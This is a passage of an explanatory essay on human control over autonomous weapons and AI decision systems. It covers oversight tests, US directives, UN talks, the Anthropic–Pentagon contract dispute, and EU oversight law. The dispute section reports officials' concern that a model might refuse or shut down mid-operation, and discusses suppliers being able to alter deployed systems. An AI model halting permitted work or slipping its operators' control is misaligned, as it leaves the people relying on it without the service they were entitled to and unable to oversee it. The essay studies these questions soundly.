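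However, the governor can apply its rules only to the information it gets from the rest of the system. A rule against striking schools would not have protected the one in Minab, because the database listed the site as military. Some of the law is also hard to write as rules. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but the law doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage can justify, so a programmer would have to choose a number. Santoro, who wants governments to settle such trade-offs in advance, would count this as progress, since the number would at least be open to challenge.

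Arkin's claim is about future machines, and he has supported a moratorium until they are good enough. The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short, but it did not test how robots would do in their place. A lower error rate would also not guarantee fewer deaths. If soldiers wrongly attack 10% of 1,000 targets, they make 100 mistakes. A machine that halves the rate but lets an army attack 3,000 targets makes 150. Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove that protection against their leaders.

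### Two tests for meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who want more than a person at the end of the process usually ask for meaningful human control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own.

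A system passes their tracking test if it responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the navy cares about sparing fishermen, its system should lower a contact's score when nets appear on camera. A system passes their tracing test if its acts can be traced to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her to account for those acts.

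Neither test requires anybody to approve individual actions.

| System | Does it respond to the right reasons? | Did someone responsible understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| The F-16's ground-collision system | Yes, in the conditions its designers tested | Yes |
| The first version of MCAS | No, it kept acting on one faulty sensor | Only partly, since Boeing misjudged its effects and pilots were not told of it |
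| A screening system that learned to look for speed | Only while hostile contacts are fast | No |

The F-16's system passes even with its pilot unconscious, while the screening system fails even with an officer who approves every entry.

An opaque system could pass the tracking test, since the test concerns how a system would behave and not what anyone knows about it, but it is hard to find out whether the system does pass. The drone that sought the light responded correctly to every reason its owners had until somebody moved the light. Trials are evidence of tracking only in conditions like those tested.

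Opacity is a more direct obstacle to tracing, though how serious it is depends on how much understanding the test requires. Doctors who prescribe lithium can predict its main effects without knowing how it works, and a commander might understand a weapon in the same way after good trials. If the test also requires knowing what trade-offs the system would make in untested situations, no one responsible for a large neural network can meet it today.

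Limits on use can make up for part of this. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes human control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators. Commanders can restrict a weapon to one area, a set period and certain kinds of target. Suppose a weapon can attack only large warships, in a stretch of sea closed to other traffic, for two hours. Even if nobody knows exactly how its network recognises a warship, the restrictions limit the harm a wrong priority can cause, and the commander who set them understands those limits. The essay also argues that operators, whom the public tends to see as the main safeguard, in some ways have the least control of the three.

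Elish's work exposes a weakness in the two tests. A person may understand a system perfectly and accept responsibility for it, but have only ten seconds to stop it. For this reason, the usual definition of meaningful human control also requires that the person have the time and power to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whose reasons a system should follow when its designer, its commander and the law disagree.

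### What American policy requires

US policy uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". It appears in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, under which designers must build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply such judgement when it uses force. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and last revised it publicly in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A 2018 US government paper explained that "appropriate" is flexible and can differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. A commander can exercise human judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without operating it by hand.

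The directive permits autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve them before development and again before forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in an urgent military need, and Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver. Some of the lesser-known provisions are stricter than the slogan. Developers must test a weapon against opponents who adapt, and repeat the tests if machine learning changes how it operates. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get an operator's input. These provisions cover much of what the tracking and tracing tests require, though they mention neither test.

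The directive's largest omission is software that only proposes targets. It does not cover the officer's list of 50, because a ranking program is not a weapon system, although the program may determine far more than a missile's guidance does. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

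Military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting guide without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the guide contrasts present practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The guide adds that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. Under human monitoring, the officer would move from in the loop to on the loop, and the system would attack unless she stopped it.

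These passages come from a chapter about the future and do not authorise anything now. The guide also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It recognises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present practice, which the directive does not require.

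Clearer guidance seemed to be left to the next version of the directive. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for AI. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which an operator on the loop could satisfy. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the short deadline raised serious questions about whether the Pentagon had analysed the risks to its own troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, a reasonable question after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

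The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December, so either the Pentagon missed the deadline or it made the change without publishing it, as it did with the targeting guide. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, so legislators may know which happened before the public does.

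Meanwhile, a new Pentagon command for autonomous warfare is due to begin initial operations by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). In October, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found that the division that explains the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI had only three of its ten posts filled in February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The watchdog also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

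### The talks at the United Nations

No international treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. The general laws of war still apply, so an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. But a person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when.

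Diplomats have discussed additional rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, so it could become a binding protocol or remain a political statement. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

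Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting treaty negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing a Swiss broadcaster and the conference's president, reports that most governments at the conference supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. It also reports that delegates changed "negotiate" in the mandate to the weaker "develop" after some objected. In earlier rounds, the United States and Russia had argued that existing law was sufficient. American diplomats added that more precise weapons could spare civilians, which is close to Arkin's position.

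The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. They have enough support to do this, since 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would bind few of the armies most likely to use such weapons. It might still affect countries that stayed out by making the weapons harder to sell or defend in public.

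The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons would come closer than any existing rule to a ban on opaque ones. It would be hard to apply, because a weapon can be entirely predictable in trials but unpredictable once an opponent changes the conditions. Inspectors could apply the ban on targeting people without knowing anything about a system's priorities, but that ban would not protect the crew of a vehicle that a weapon attacks as an object.

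### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments debated what armies may do, Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. The Pentagon began using the company's Claude model in March 2025 under usage rules written for government customers. That September, it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing a court filing, reports Anthropic's account that it gave up every restriction except the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards of its own. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to the national security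 supply chain, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better evidence of reliability could in principle answer the first argument, but not the dignity objection. Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance rests on fundamental rights.

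The Pentagon held that the law should determine how it uses what it buys. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also argued that a model with too many restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation. An elected government has a strong claim to make military decisions without asking a contractor, and commanders do not want software that its seller can change during a war. But a contract can limit how a model is used without giving the seller a hidden way to interfere with it. The Pentagon could forbid such interference by contract and still respect the seller's refusal to supply the model for one purpose. It could also buy a different model for that purpose.

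Both sides were worried about opacity. Anthropic doubted that anyone could be sure how its model would choose targets, and the Pentagon had the same doubt about when the model would refuse. Removing a clause from a contract doesn't resolve either doubt, because the model learned its behaviour in training and may hesitate or comply in cases that neither party foresaw. "All lawful uses" is also a broader permission than it sounds, because Directive 3000.09 and the laws of war both allow some autonomous weapons.

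Hegseth had issued the designation under two laws, and courts ruled differently on each. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail.

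Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to almost any government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three successful requests are weak evidence for this prediction without a count of the requests that failed.

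The courts considering the designation have not been asked whether a language model is reliable enough to choose whom to kill. The June memorandum tries to remove suppliers' leverage. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that many people see the contract rule as a response to Anthropic. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an earlier Pentagon order that would require every vendor to accept "any lawful use". If these measures work, a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model will need the government's agreement to fix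 it.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For the civilian systems it classes as high-risk, including many of those used in courts, welfare offices, banks and hospitals, Article 14 is unusually specific about human oversight. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can

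- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a watch list, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

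Article 14 addresses understanding and power more thoroughly than the American directive. But awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because people keep over-relying on advice even after being warned about the bias. A second reviewer also adds little if both follow the same score, since they will confirm the same false matches.

Nobody knows yet how much understanding Article 14 requires for an opaque model. A provider could argue that published error rates are enough, but a court could decide that overseers need to know what the system gives weight to. The answer will take time because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. An amending law that came into force in July moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

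Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right doesn't apply if a contract requires such a decision, the person has explicitly consented or the law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision, but only after the system has made it.

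An obvious way to evade the word "solely" is to have an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court rejected this approach in cases where Uber had dismissed drivers, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a German woman who had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-reference agency, gave the bank a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. The court therefore treated the party with real authority, rather than only formal authority,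 as the one making the decision.

Judges will need a way to tell how strongly an organisation relies on a score. Comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off gives better evidence than checking how often decisions match the score, since a careful lender would often agree with a good score. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 people who score just below the cut-off and eight of every 100 who score just above it. The two groups are nearly identical in other ways, so the score accounts for about 90 of the 98 refusals, even if an employee formally makes each decision.

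A person affected by such a decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025, the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract worth €10 a month. It held that a complicated formula would not satisfy this right. She has to be able to follow the explanation, and the court suggested telling her how much a change in her personal data would have altered the result. A company can do this without being able to interpret its model, by running her case again with one detail changed. She would learn what would have got her the contract, but she still couldn't tell whether the model treats people like her unfairly.
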